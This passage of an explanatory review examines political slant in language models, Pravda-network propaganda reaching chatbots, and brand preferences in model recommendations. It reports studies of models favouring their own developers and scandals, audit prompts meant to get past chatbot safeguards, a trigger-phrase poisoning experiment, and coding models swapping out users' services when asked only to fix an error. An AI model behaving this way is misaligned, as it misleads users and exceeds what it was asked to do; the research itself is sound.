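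Post-training could also push different companies' models in the same direction. The LessWrong essay suggests that racist abuse online often appears next to praise for Donald Trump, so training a model to avoid the abuse also makes it more likely to avoid ordinary conservative positions. It also suggests that developers want one model to suit users worldwide, and that a moderate position elsewhere can be left-wing in the United States. Both ideas are plausible but untested. A developer could test the first by post-training two copies of a base model, one with the examples about abuse and one without.

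Outsiders can do little of this for the leading models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the training data only as a proprietary mix of public web information, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Two June 2026 papers by the political scientist Wendy Tam therefore examine the internals of an open-weight model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

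Llama processes text in 32 steps called layers, and after each layer it represents the text so far as a list of 4,096 numbers. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the post-trained model and, at each layer, fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the author's party from these numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total indicates a Republican and a negative one a Democrat. The weights define a direction in the space of possible lists, and moving a list in that direction raises its total, which shifts the probe's prediction toward Republican.

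At layer 18, if one picks a Republican and a Democratic tweet at random, the Republican one gets the higher total about 94% of the time. When Tam simply asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. (Many of the tweets have no political content.)

Tam then shifted the numbers along this direction while the model was writing. After the opening "Medicare for All would", the model praised a fairer system when shifted left, but when shifted right it wrote "a nightmare for taxpayers" and added an apparently invented quotation from a Republican congressman. Removing the direction did not reliably make the text neutral. The model then continued the same opening by calling the policy a step back for patient care, so at least some of its slant must come from something other than this direction.

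*The Neutral Mask* compares this model with its base version on 84 openings. The base model tended to imitate whoever might have written the opening. It continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the voice of that conservative think tank and wrote about the American Civil Liberties Union as "we". It called abortion access a right and Medicare for All a disaster. The post-trained model described the two organisations from outside and listed arguments for and against. Its scores along the partisan direction covered less than a quarter of the base model's range, but the direction was still there, and shifting the numbers along it still produced partisan text. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the model's normal output.

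This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Tam fitted the probe only to the post-trained model and concedes that the base model's scores may not have a partisan meaning, so the claim that the same structure existed before post-training is an inference. Any model that can explain what each party wants also has to distinguish between the parties, so having a partisan direction does not make a model slanted. The post-trained model's text was balanced even though nearly all its scores were on the Republican side of zero.

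Evidence from one small model, Llama 3.1, is enough to show that balanced answers and a usable partisan direction can coexist. A model that answers neutral questions evenly may therefore still give slanted answers to a user who sounds like a partisan, which fits what Macmillan-Scott and colleagues observed in other models. The evidence cannot show where ChatGPT's lean comes from, because Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and its post-training used no reinforcement learning, which other developers use heavily. The question for training data is whether a base model's imitations lean left on average. Ceron and colleagues found that those of the Olmo 3 base model did, though less strongly than the finished chatbot.

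### What counts as neutral

These tests use different standards of neutrality. The Post's count favors chatbots that present both sides. The article also notes that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty although most Americans support it, which implies that a neutral chatbot should stay close to the typical voter's views. The LessWrong essay defends answers that follow the evidence even when one party dislikes the result, as with research on the harm tariffs do.

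The death penalty shows how these standards conflict. Suppose a user asks whether the United States should keep it:

- **Equal space:** The chatbot gives the case for keeping it and the case for abolishing it at the same length, without a recommendation.
- **The median voter:** It recommends keeping the death penalty, because most Americans want to.
- **Fidelity to evidence:** It reports what research has found about deterrence, costs and wrongful convictions, even if most of the findings favour one side. It then explains that these facts cannot settle whether the state may execute people, and makes no recommendation.

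Readers of all parties seem to like answers that give opposing views equal space, but someone must decide which views deserve it. In February 2024, Gemini would not say whether Hitler or Musk's memes had done more harm to society, and Google quickly corrected the answer. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a chatbot presenting both sides would be treating facts as opinions.

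Matching a chatbot's default views to the median voter's gives them some democratic legitimacy, but the median voter's views differ from country to country and change over time. A chatbot could become "biased" after an election even if none of its answers changed. Hall defends a milder version, in which the public judges whether answers are slanted but does not dictate their conclusions. A balanced answer on the death penalty would meet that standard even though it does not endorse the majority's view.

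Fidelity to evidence is the only one of the three standards that directly protects accuracy, and it works well for questions such as whether a vaccine is safe. It helps less with most questions in these tests, because people who agree on the facts can still disagree about punishment or taxation. Hall wants chatbots to state the facts plainly where the evidence is overwhelming and to set out the competing views where a question depends on values. Developers would have to decide which questions belong in which group, and Hall wants them to publish how they decide.

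## Propaganda published to reach AI systems

Chinese state media seem to have influenced American chatbots without anyone in Beijing intending it, as Waight and colleagues believe. Other propagandists may be publishing text for AI systems on purpose. The best-documented case of such alleged data seeding is the Pravda network, a group of nearly identical websites that repost pro-Kremlin news in dozens of languages. (The network is separate from the Russian news site Pravda.ru.)

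### How much the network publishes

VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024. It attributes the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites do no reporting of their own. Software copies articles from Russian media such as RT and TASS and from pro-Russian Telegram channels, then translates them for sites aimed at particular countries, languages or people, including one each for Estonia, Cameroon and Emmanuel Macron.

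The most quoted estimate of the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The nonprofit picked ten of the network's 97 sites at random and counted what each published in 48 hours in January or early February 2025. It then multiplied the average, 213 articles, by the number of sites and extended the result to a year.

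The estimate of 3.6 million articles a year is very rough. The Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles in the sample, and without it the same calculation gives about 2 million a year. The site aimed at the United States was not in the sample but published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, and adding it gives about 9 million. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) presents the 3.6 million as the network's output in 2024, a year the sample did not cover. According to Pulse Z, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, found about 6,000 articles a day in 2024, or 2.2 million in the year, and later as many as 23,000 a day. Since the network posts the same reports on many sites and in many languages, the number of different stories must be much smaller.

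### Whether AI systems are the intended audience

Hardly anyone reads these sites. According to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, one of the English-language sites had 955 visitors a month and the site about NATO had 1,006, compared with an estimated 14.4 million for RT. The network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project found that the sites have no search function, are badly formatted and do not scroll properly. The sites are much more convenient for crawlers. *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, describes how the English-language site provides a sitemap for them, which lists pages to copy.

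John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces pro-Kremlin fake news in Moscow, said publicly at a meeting there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI."

All this evidence is circumstantial, and none of it comes from the people who run the network. Dougan is known for his own fake local news sites, so his speech shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but not that TigerWeb had adopted it. The American Sunlight Project wrote only that the network "may have been custom-built" to flood language models. It also considered that the operators may simply want to saturate the web with pro-Russian content, or may be relying on people's tendency to believe a claim they see in several places. Eight days later, NewsGuard wrote that it "has confirmed" the aim of influencing AI, but its evidence did not justify that claim.

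Chatbots are also unlikely to have been the original target, because by NewsGuard's account the network started in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The operators may have changed their aims since. Low readership and ugly pages would also fit a contractor who is paid for volume. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) points out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Sitemaps are normal on sites designed to appear in search results, and VIGINUM found that the network's operators work hard to make its pages appear there. The safest inference is that the operators want search engines to find their pages. Chatbots use search engines, so the pages would reach AI systems whether or not the operators had planned it.

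### Three audits

Three audits have measured how often chatbots repeat Kremlin claims, with very different results. The newest and largest appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026, and Greene and Shapiro (2026) summarise their audit for general readers in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | Greene and Shapiro |
|---|---|---|---|
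| Published | March 2025 | October 2025 | December 2026 |
| Systems tested | 10 chatbots | 4 chatbots | 5 models |
| Questions | 45, on 15 false claims | 13 | 6,000 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 | Nearly 90,000 |
| Source of the questions | False claims spread by the network | Claims spread by the network, some of them widely debunked | Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine |
| What counts against the chatbot | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | Confirming the claim | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative |
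| Result | 33% | 5% | Under 10% |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap between the first two. NewsGuard asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as a "malign actor" trying to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes by getting around its safeguards. A chatbot that obeyed every malign prompt and answered all the others correctly would therefore score 33%. NewsGuard gives a single rate for all three kinds of prompt, so readers cannot tell how close the real chatbots came to this pattern.

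But chatbots also gave false answers without being asked to lie. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten replied as if Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network, which was never available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether he had banned it, and told the chatbots to begin with yes or no, explain the answer and list their sources. Their wording encourages a chatbot to check the claim, while NewsGuard's encourages it to supply a reason.

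The audits also score answers differently. Suppose a chatbot replies that a claim has been reported but that it cannot confirm it. NewsGuard would count this as misinformation if the reply repeated the claim with only a caveat, or as a non-response if it gave no judgment. Alyukov and colleagues sorted answers only by whether they confirmed the claim, so the same reply would probably count in the chatbot's favour. NewsGuard found that chatbots refuted the false claim in only 48% of answers, while another 18% were non-responses. The later audit has no comparable refutation figure, because "did not confirm" covers both firm refutations and noncommittal answers.

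The two audits are much closer on how often chatbots linked to the network. NewsGuard found such links in 56 of 450 answers (12%), and Alyukov and colleagues found them in 34 of 416 (8%), or 9% on the five questions taken from NewsGuard's report. The audits differ mainly in their results on how chatbots handled the claims, and those results depend heavily on how the questions are worded and the answers scored.

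### What a larger sample changes

Greene and Shapiro say that earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they lacked scale, but a small sample makes a result less certain without, by itself, pushing it up. A better reason, given in the abstract of their preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), is that earlier researchers did not explain clearly how they chose their questions. Anyone who picks claims because they have fooled chatbots before will find a high failure rate, whether they test fifteen claims or fifteen hundred.

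Both figures are still very uncertain. If all thirty answers about each of NewsGuard's 15 claims had been the same, the margin of error on its 33% would be about 24 points in either direction. The answers did vary, so the true margin is smaller, but 450 answers about 15 claims are much weaker evidence than 450 answers about 450 claims. The 5% figure has the same weakness. Each of the 13 questions produced 32 answers, so one more question that fooled every chatbot would have raised the rate to about 12%.

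Greene and Shapiro largely avoid this problem. Their software writes questions based on documented propaganda and news items, then rates the models' answers. Judging by the totals, it asked each model each question about three times. Fewer than 10% of answers agreed with the Kremlin's narratives even when the questions were based on propaganda, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. These results are the best available evidence of how often users in general will see such answers.

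It applies less to someone who has just seen a fabricated video and asks a chatbot why the event in it happened. NewsGuard's leading questions resemble that situation more closely. The material tested also differs, since a Kremlin narrative can be an argument about who is to blame for the war, while NewsGuard used only claims it could prove false. A model could repeat the false claims without endorsing the arguments, or the reverse.

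The models also did well on different measures. Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's account when presenting it, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with the Kremlin's positions. Together, the models questioned the Kremlin's perspective in more than half of the answers that presented it. The remaining answers, possibly a large minority, gave readers that perspective without any correction.

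### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues explain the links to the Pravda network as a result of data voids, topics on which little reliable text exists. Researchers first used the term for search engines. A search engine returns unreliable pages if no others match the query, and chatbots that search the web have the same problem.

One of their questions was whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Journalists have written widely about Russian claims of secret American laboratories, but they have little reason to mention Armenia or the number 13, because someone made up these details. Fabricated details can thus create a data void, in which the page that best matches the question may be the one containing the falsehood.

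The pattern of links fits this explanation. Three questions were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to them linked to the network. Five questions closely matched obscure Pravda stories and produced 20 links in 160 answers. The other 14 links came from NewsGuard's questions, which are also very specific. Nearly all the links came from Microsoft's Copilot, so the choice of chatbot mattered at least as much as the question.

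Data voids explain the false answers much less well. Alyukov and colleagues found 21 answers that supported a false claim, but only four cited Pravda links in support. Google's Gemini gave about two thirds of the false answers and never linked to the network. It may have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training or made up its answers. The researchers doubt that it made them up, because several chatbots gave false answers to the same questions, but they say they can't rule it out.

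Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to "information gaps, not manipulation", but a manipulator can benefit from an information gap. They argue that successful data seeding would produce links on all kinds of questions, not just obscure ones. But planted text should have its greatest effect where it has the least competition, so seeding should also produce links confined to obscure questions. They also argue that the network copies pro-Kremlin news indiscriminately and does not appear to look for gaps. This is evidence against careful targeting, but an operator could still publish millions of pages and have some of them happen to cover subjects nobody else has written about.

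Other researchers think hostile states may deliberately seek out data voids to influence chatbots (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). More reporting on neglected subjects would help if voids arise by themselves, but journalists will always be behind if propagandists can create a new void by inventing a detail.

### Tests on newer chatbots

In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access on 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran. They asked one neutral and one leading question about each narrative, and left out malign prompts. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, included accurate analysis and reached the right conclusion.

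In NewsGuard's audit of March 2025, the debunking rate was 48%. Chatbots may have improved since then, but the removal of malign prompts could explain the whole difference. If none of the 150 malign prompts in the earlier audit had produced a debunk, the chatbots would have debunked the claim in 72% of the other 300 answers, which is almost the new rate. The narratives and some of the chatbots were also different.

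NPR's most useful addition is a comparison with ordinary search, since people who don't ask a chatbot will usually look on Google. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots left the false narrative unchallenged less often than search results did. The AI summaries above search results failed more often, although Google's usually debunked the claim, while Microsoft Bing's usually did not. AI answers cited state media about as often as search engines linked to it.

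Some answers were hard to classify. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. A fake video had imitated the magazine. Meta AI added in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count such answers as debunks, and this one would probably have counted as misinformation under NewsGuard's 2025 rules. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and that real users rarely ask such questions.

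The British think tank Demos tested AI models on more lurid claims, according to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026). Demos researchers took 50 narratives from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it, and the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. The researchers asked five models questions based on these narratives in English, French and German.

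Of the models' answers, 16.6% endorsed the foundation's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was a sanctioned organisation, and 52% rejected the claims in some way. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence that processed human flesh was going to Ukrainian army warehouses and shops.

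At least some of these models differ from the ones most people use. OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 Mini had been available only to developers and that it has since retired the model. Mistral, whose model also repeated a claim, said the test used its raw model rather than its finished assistant. These objections are fair for ChatGPT, but companies build their own chatbots on models like these, and users of those chatbots don't get the finished product's protections.

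*ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (The Insider, 2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders also found that most chatbots give users access to content from RT and Sputnik, which the EU has banned. This finding concerns what chatbots retrieve and whether they comply with sanctions. It is not evidence of data seeding, because RT is an openly state-run outlet with millions of human readers.

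### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

The audits so far mostly concern pages that chatbots look up. DFRLab asked whether the network's pages could also reach training corpora. Common Crawl's archive contained 37 pages from the network's main English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A single monthly crawl has some two billion pages, so all 40,000 would make up about 0.002% of one crawl. But they could make up a far larger share of the pages on a subject such as alleged American laboratories in Ukraine.

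A page in Common Crawl is used to train a model only if the developer uses that crawl and the page survives text extraction, filtering and deduplication. Deduplication may remove a Pravda article copied from RT, though translations into other languages would probably survive. Large developers also run their own crawlers and may block known propaganda sites, so Common Crawl isn't an exact record of what they collected.

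To look for text that remained after these steps, DFRLab gave the 405-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the openings of known articles and tested whether it had memorised the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 RT article about American laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times that year. Meta very likely trained the model on this text, whether from RT's site or from copies elsewhere. But RT wrote the article for its readers, and nothing suggests that anyone planted it for AI systems.

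The same test cannot yet provide evidence about the Pravda network, because Meta's training data for this model end in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab's statement that training data have "already been compromised" therefore rests on other material, mainly the RT article and some press releases.

Other campaigns seem to have left little trace. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, but Meta's model reproduced none of the text that DFRLab tested. DFRLab rightly concludes that pages in Common Crawl don't always end up in a training corpus, but its test doesn't show that Meta left these pages out. A page that appeared only once could have had some influence on the model even if the model can't reproduce any of it.

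Common Crawl saved empty pages in place of articles from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other names. The articles appear only after a browser runs a program on the page, which Common Crawl's crawler does not do. The choice to load them this way probably had nothing to do with AI. The press releases on Glassbridge's sites load normally, and the model reproduced one almost verbatim, a press release advertising a documentary by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN on the twentieth anniversary of the Iraq War.

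DFRLab warns that a successful campaign would compromise a model permanently. It cites the 250-document experiment, but that experiment planted a response to a trigger phrase, not a political opinion. DFRLab also overlooks post-training, which removed most of the planted preferences in the larger models that Graf and colleagues tested. It is right, however, that a developer can block a website from retrieval in an afternoon but cannot remove what a model has already learned as quickly.

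Propaganda can also reach models less directly, through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, from March 2025, counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, including 922 in Russian, 580 in Ukrainian and 133 in English. Most developers train on Wikipedia, so a claim that an editor takes from one of these sites could reach a model as part of a Wikipedia article. But a link alone does not add the linked article to the training data. Many of the links support harmless or even anti-Kremlin content, since Ukrainian editors used the network's sites to document Russian military losses, so the count is better evidence that propaganda could enter Wikipedia this way than that it has.

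### Which studies can tell training from retrieval

News reports have often confused propaganda that chatbots retrieve with propaganda in their training data. NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported the next day that the articles had entered the training data. NewsGuard is partly to blame, because its report also explains at length how propaganda in training data could change a model. The confusion has also affected decisions about training data. *TildeOpen LLM* cites NewsGuard's figure as one reason for filtering Russian text out of a training corpus, although the audit did not test what any model had learned in training.

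At least some of NewsGuard's results must have come from retrieval. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, and no developer could have trained a new model on that article and released it in the two weeks before NewsGuard published its report on 6 March. Training on Pravda pages is also unlikely to explain the rest, since DFRLab counted only 37 pages from the main English site in Common Crawl a few months earlier. The chatbots could still have learned the older claims from RT or other Russian sources.

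A link to a page is good evidence that a chatbot retrieved it, which is one reason the American think tank FDD (2026) studied citations. It considered the poisoning of training data harder to measure because researchers have no universal standard for bias. But counting citations also has limits. Alyukov and colleagues found that a chatbot may cite a page from the Pravda network while refuting the claim on it, or support a false claim without linking to the network.

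An Estonian benchmark instead tests models with web search switched off. According to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda*, the researchers wrote neutral, biased and malicious questions in English, Estonian and Russian about subjects such as Crimea, the history of NATO and the annexation of the Baltic states. An LLM judge, calibrated to agree with experts from the Estonian group Propastop, then rated how well each model resisted the propaganda. Without web search, any failure must come from the model itself, though it could result from either pretraining or post-training. Russian state media have also covered these subjects for so long that a bad score would not show that the Pravda network in particular was responsible.

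A better test of data seeding would use claims that appeared only on the network's sites. Researchers could ask a model the same questions with search on and off, and compare claims published before and after its training cutoff. If the model repeated only the older claims with search off, it probably learned them in training. If it repeated both old and new claims, but only with search on, blocking the sites from retrieval would be enough to stop it repeating them.

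## Brands, marketing and commercial preference

Companies want chatbots to recommend their products, and some pay marketing firms to place text where chatbots will find it. A chatbot can also favour a brand when nobody has paid for or planned it, because the model picked up the preference from ordinary web text or in post-training. Researchers look for unplanned preferences by questioning many models with web search switched off. To show paid manipulation, they need to find both the text a marketer published and a chatbot that used it.

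### The brand a model names and the brand it picks

Most models answer "Nike" when asked to name a running shoe brand, but they usually recommend Brooks. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) looked for such differences in 102 models and 42 product categories, including airlines, beer and cloud providers. Each model had to name a brand, choose one and recommend one, eight times each. In a fourth test, the model first gave a recommendation and then said which brand it would pick.

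| Task | Categories in which the models' most common answer changed | Answers matching the brand the model usually named |
|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | – | 89% |
| Choose a brand | 6 of 42 | 73% |
| Recommend a brand | 16 of 42 | 57% |
| Recommend, then pick one | 26 of 42 | 31% |

The most common answer changed from Delta to Singapore Airlines, from Google to DuckDuckGo and from WhatsApp to Signal when the task changed from naming a brand to picking one. Parikh describes the picked brands as mostly niche and specialist. That description fits Signal and Brooks, but the picks also include Apple laptops, Sony cameras and T-Mobile.

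The fall from 89% to 31% suggests that the models no longer give the obvious brand much priority, but do not reject it. In the last test, the brand that a model usually named was among its recommendations 83% of the time, and when it was, the model picked it in 37% of cases. Drawing at random from the list would have given about 30%. Random choice cannot explain why the models agree with each other, however. On average, the most common brand in a category still received at least 60% of the answers.

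### How post-training changes the pick

Parikh traced the preference through three models from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published a version of each from every stage of training. Pretraining already leads models to associate some brands with recommendations. The base version of Tulu 3 completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, but it completed "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10.

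Supervised fine-tuning on example answers comes next, followed by preference optimisation with DPO. Parikh compared the stages by giving every version a list of three brands and starting its reply with "I'd pick". The list contained the brand that the 102 models usually named, the one they usually picked and a third. The table shows the probability of the picked brand relative to the named one, averaged over the 26 categories in which the two differ.

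| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Change during DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points |

Reinforcement learning, the final stage, made little further difference to these probabilities.

Counting brands in the preference data would not have predicted the change. Parikh searched Olmo 3's 260,000 pairs of answers for requests for advice in the 26 categories and checked which brand each answer mentioned first. The picked brand came first in three preferred answers and one rejected answer, and the market leader came first in five of each. So few examples can hardly have taught the model to prefer Brooks.

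The model may instead have learned something more general, because its answers also changed on subjects unrelated to brands. When Olmo 3 7B had to choose a sauce, the probability of ketchup fell from 72% in the base model to 6% after DPO, while that of pesto rose from 5% to 67%. DPO also tended to favour brands that were less obvious choices for the base model, but the correlation was weak (between −0.14 and −0.23).

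Parikh suspects that the preference comes from the AI systems that judge which answers are better. GPT-4o rated the answers for Tulu 3, and DPO moved Tulu's picks 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends, with a margin of error from 2 to 14. This result supports the suspicion only modestly, because Parikh had to use a newer GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers. In a similar test, the Olmo models showed no clear movement towards the brands that Alibaba's Qwen 3 recommends, although Qwen 3 had written half of their preferred answers.

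The evidence for DPO is also weaker for Olmo 3 7B than it appears in the table. When Parikh had this model write out its picks from lists it had produced itself, it chose the picked brand 34% of the time before DPO, 36% after DPO and 42% after reinforcement learning. The 24-point change in probability therefore barely affected the written answers at that stage. In the other two models, the written answers changed by 11 and 15 points during DPO. Post-training clearly matters in all three models, but it is less certain which stage matters, and the models share much of their training recipe.

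### Familiar brands and unknown ones

A model that recommends Brooks over Nike may still disfavor unknown brands. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (June 2026) had three commercial models choose among ten skincare products with the same rating, price, number of reviews and ingredients. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, in both English and Chinese.

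Products rarely match so exactly, and a familiar name matters mainly when they do. The real brand's advantage shrank quickly once the products differed. An invented brand rated just 0.1 stars higher won 64% of the time, though only 22% of the time with Claude Sonnet, compared with 92% with GPT-4o-mini.

False evidence can also break the tie between products with equal specifications. An invented brand won 73% of the time if its description cited a clinical trial that never took place, while claims of limited stock worked only 12% of the time. When one invented brand used such false evidence, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to about 20%. When all nine invented brands did so, the real brand's share recovered to 94%, presumably because the claims no longer distinguished any product from the others.

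*The Popular Get More Popular*, a November 2026 audit by Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, examined real brands in the Italian market. It collected 19,200 answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity to questions about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance and travel. It measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy search for it on Google. Brands in the most popular fifth appeared between 1.4 and 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

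Popular brands may deserve more recommendations, since people often search for products that are good or easy to buy. Monaco and colleagues therefore had four models rank five real product pages, and changed only the names on one of them. The page had an average rank of 3.21 under its own brand and 3.65 under an invented one. Under other real brands, it ranked no better with the more popular brand than with the less popular one. These results suggest that a recognisable name improves a page's rank, but that a more famous name doesn't improve it further.

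Web search did not weaken the advantage of popular brands. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred with search off and 0.89 more with it on. Training can still favor popular brands when search is on, because what a model has learned affects what it looks up. In travel, GPT-5.5's first search query already contained 45% of the most popular brands that it went on to mention, compared with 7% of the least popular. Answers based on similar searches also mentioned similar brands, so the recommendations probably depended on the pages the model found as well as on its training.

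### How models can favour known brands and pass over market leaders

The audit included only brands that at least one system had mentioned five times, so it could not detect established brands that every system omitted. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by compiling lists of competing brands mainly from market data. They asked six models for recommendations in five product categories, with web search off. The models often left out established brands. How prominently they recommended a brand had more to do with how much people searched for it and discussed it online than with conventional measures of its popularity.

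Malthouse and colleagues could get the models to recommend some of the missing brands by describing what was distinctive about them, so the models had learned something about those brands. Describing a customer's needs also changed the recommendations, and Monaco and colleagues found that adding a description of the buyer somewhat reduced the advantage of popular brands. Parikh's short questions contained no such information, so the results may exaggerate how uniform the advice to real customers is.

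Suppose a chatbot is asked about running shoes, lists Brooks, Nike, Asics and Hoka, and then picks Brooks. Nike succeeds in an audit that counts mentions but loses in Parikh's test because the chatbot picked another brand. A company founded last month does not appear, because the model has learned nothing about it. The model thus favours brands it knows over those it doesn't, but it need not favour the largest of the brands it knows.

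Pretraining and post-training may explain different parts of this pattern. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) argues that if only a brand's frequency in the pretraining text mattered, recommendations would be more concentrated on large brands than the market is. Post-training rewards helpful and even-handed answers, which could reduce this concentration. This explanation is consistent with Parikh's results, but none of the experiments discussed here varied a brand's frequency in the corpus and then tracked the effect through post-training.

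### Developers' own assistants and scandals

When Parikh asked for an AI assistant, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models. Parikh found no such favouritism towards the developers' other products. Google's models recommended Google Search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

A model could favour its own name even if its developer never trained it to advertise. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which GPT-4o and Gemini were told either their real identity or each other's, then evaluated candidates and software. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched the identity they had been told. The model was the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the stated identity. Developers normally teach a model its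 name and maker in post-training, and this alone might lead Claude to recommend Claude, although the paper did not test that explanation.

Some models are also less critical of their own developer's scandals. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), a preregistered study, gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, with 25 different ways of asking for a response. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed stories about their own company more favourably than expected from how they discussed other companies. The study found no evidence of this for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

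The comparison with other companies matters because some scandals are more serious than others. If every model is lenient about a company's billing errors, leniency from that company's own model is little evidence of bias. The effect was largest for xAI, at 0.15 on a scale where 1 means complete favour towards the model's own company and complete hostility to the rest. One of the most extreme examples concerned a blog post about Grok looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering a question on Israel and Gaza. Grok 4.3 advised the user to change nothing and praised xAI's transparency.

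Finke and Casper leave open whether developers intended this. A company could have rewarded favourable answers, or the model could have generalised from learning its own identity. Outsiders cannot tell which happened from the answers alone. Generalisation also does not explain why Google's models showed no such effect.

### Cloud services in generated code

When a model writes code, it may also choose which company's services the code uses, and the programmer may not notice. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) found that seven models, now outdated, mostly used services from Google and Amazon. For speech recognition, DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services 98.6% of the time. Models sometimes replaced a service already in the user's code, even when the user had only asked them to fix an error.

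If every model favours Google, the reason may be that Google's services are popular or well documented. To separate this from bias towards a model's own developer, *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models whose developers sell cloud services, or have a close partner that does, with three models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. The tests covered 20 kinds of programming task for which several providers offer comparable services.

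Six of the ten models favoured the services of their developer or its partner significantly more than the three comparison models did. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest difference, using Google's services 18.8 percentage points more often. When the models worked as agents and wrote ten-file programs, this difference rose to 39.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro used Google's services less often than the comparison models when writing single pieces of code, but 16.3 points more often when working as an agent.

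Models also tended to repeat an early choice of provider. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google in the first file, Google's share in later files with unrelated tasks was 90%. Some of this is sensible, since a program with a single provider is easier to maintain. But Catal and colleagues had a suitable comparison for five models, and four of them stayed with their own provider more than the comparison models did.

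Parikh's finding that developers do not favour their other products therefore does not extend to code. Catal and colleagues did not test the cause. Google's training data may contain more of its own documentation and programs, for example, or its post-training may reward code that runs on its own systems. They tested only the models' default behaviour, with no sponsor involved, so their results do not show paid influence.

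Models can also favor a supplier that their developer does not own. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Anthropic's programming agent 2,430 open-ended requests that named no tools. For hosting JavaScript projects, it chose the company Vercel every time. According to Amplifying, which published the results, the agent never made a traditional cloud provider its first choice, even though one such provider, Amazon, is a major investor in Anthropic.

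Amplifying sells measurements of this kind, and its headlines deserve caution. It first summarised the study as showing that Claude Code "builds, not buys", but in a later edition it described the same results as those of "a model that buys". That edition found that newer Claude models more often write a feature themselves than choose any supplier.

### The trade in AI recommendations

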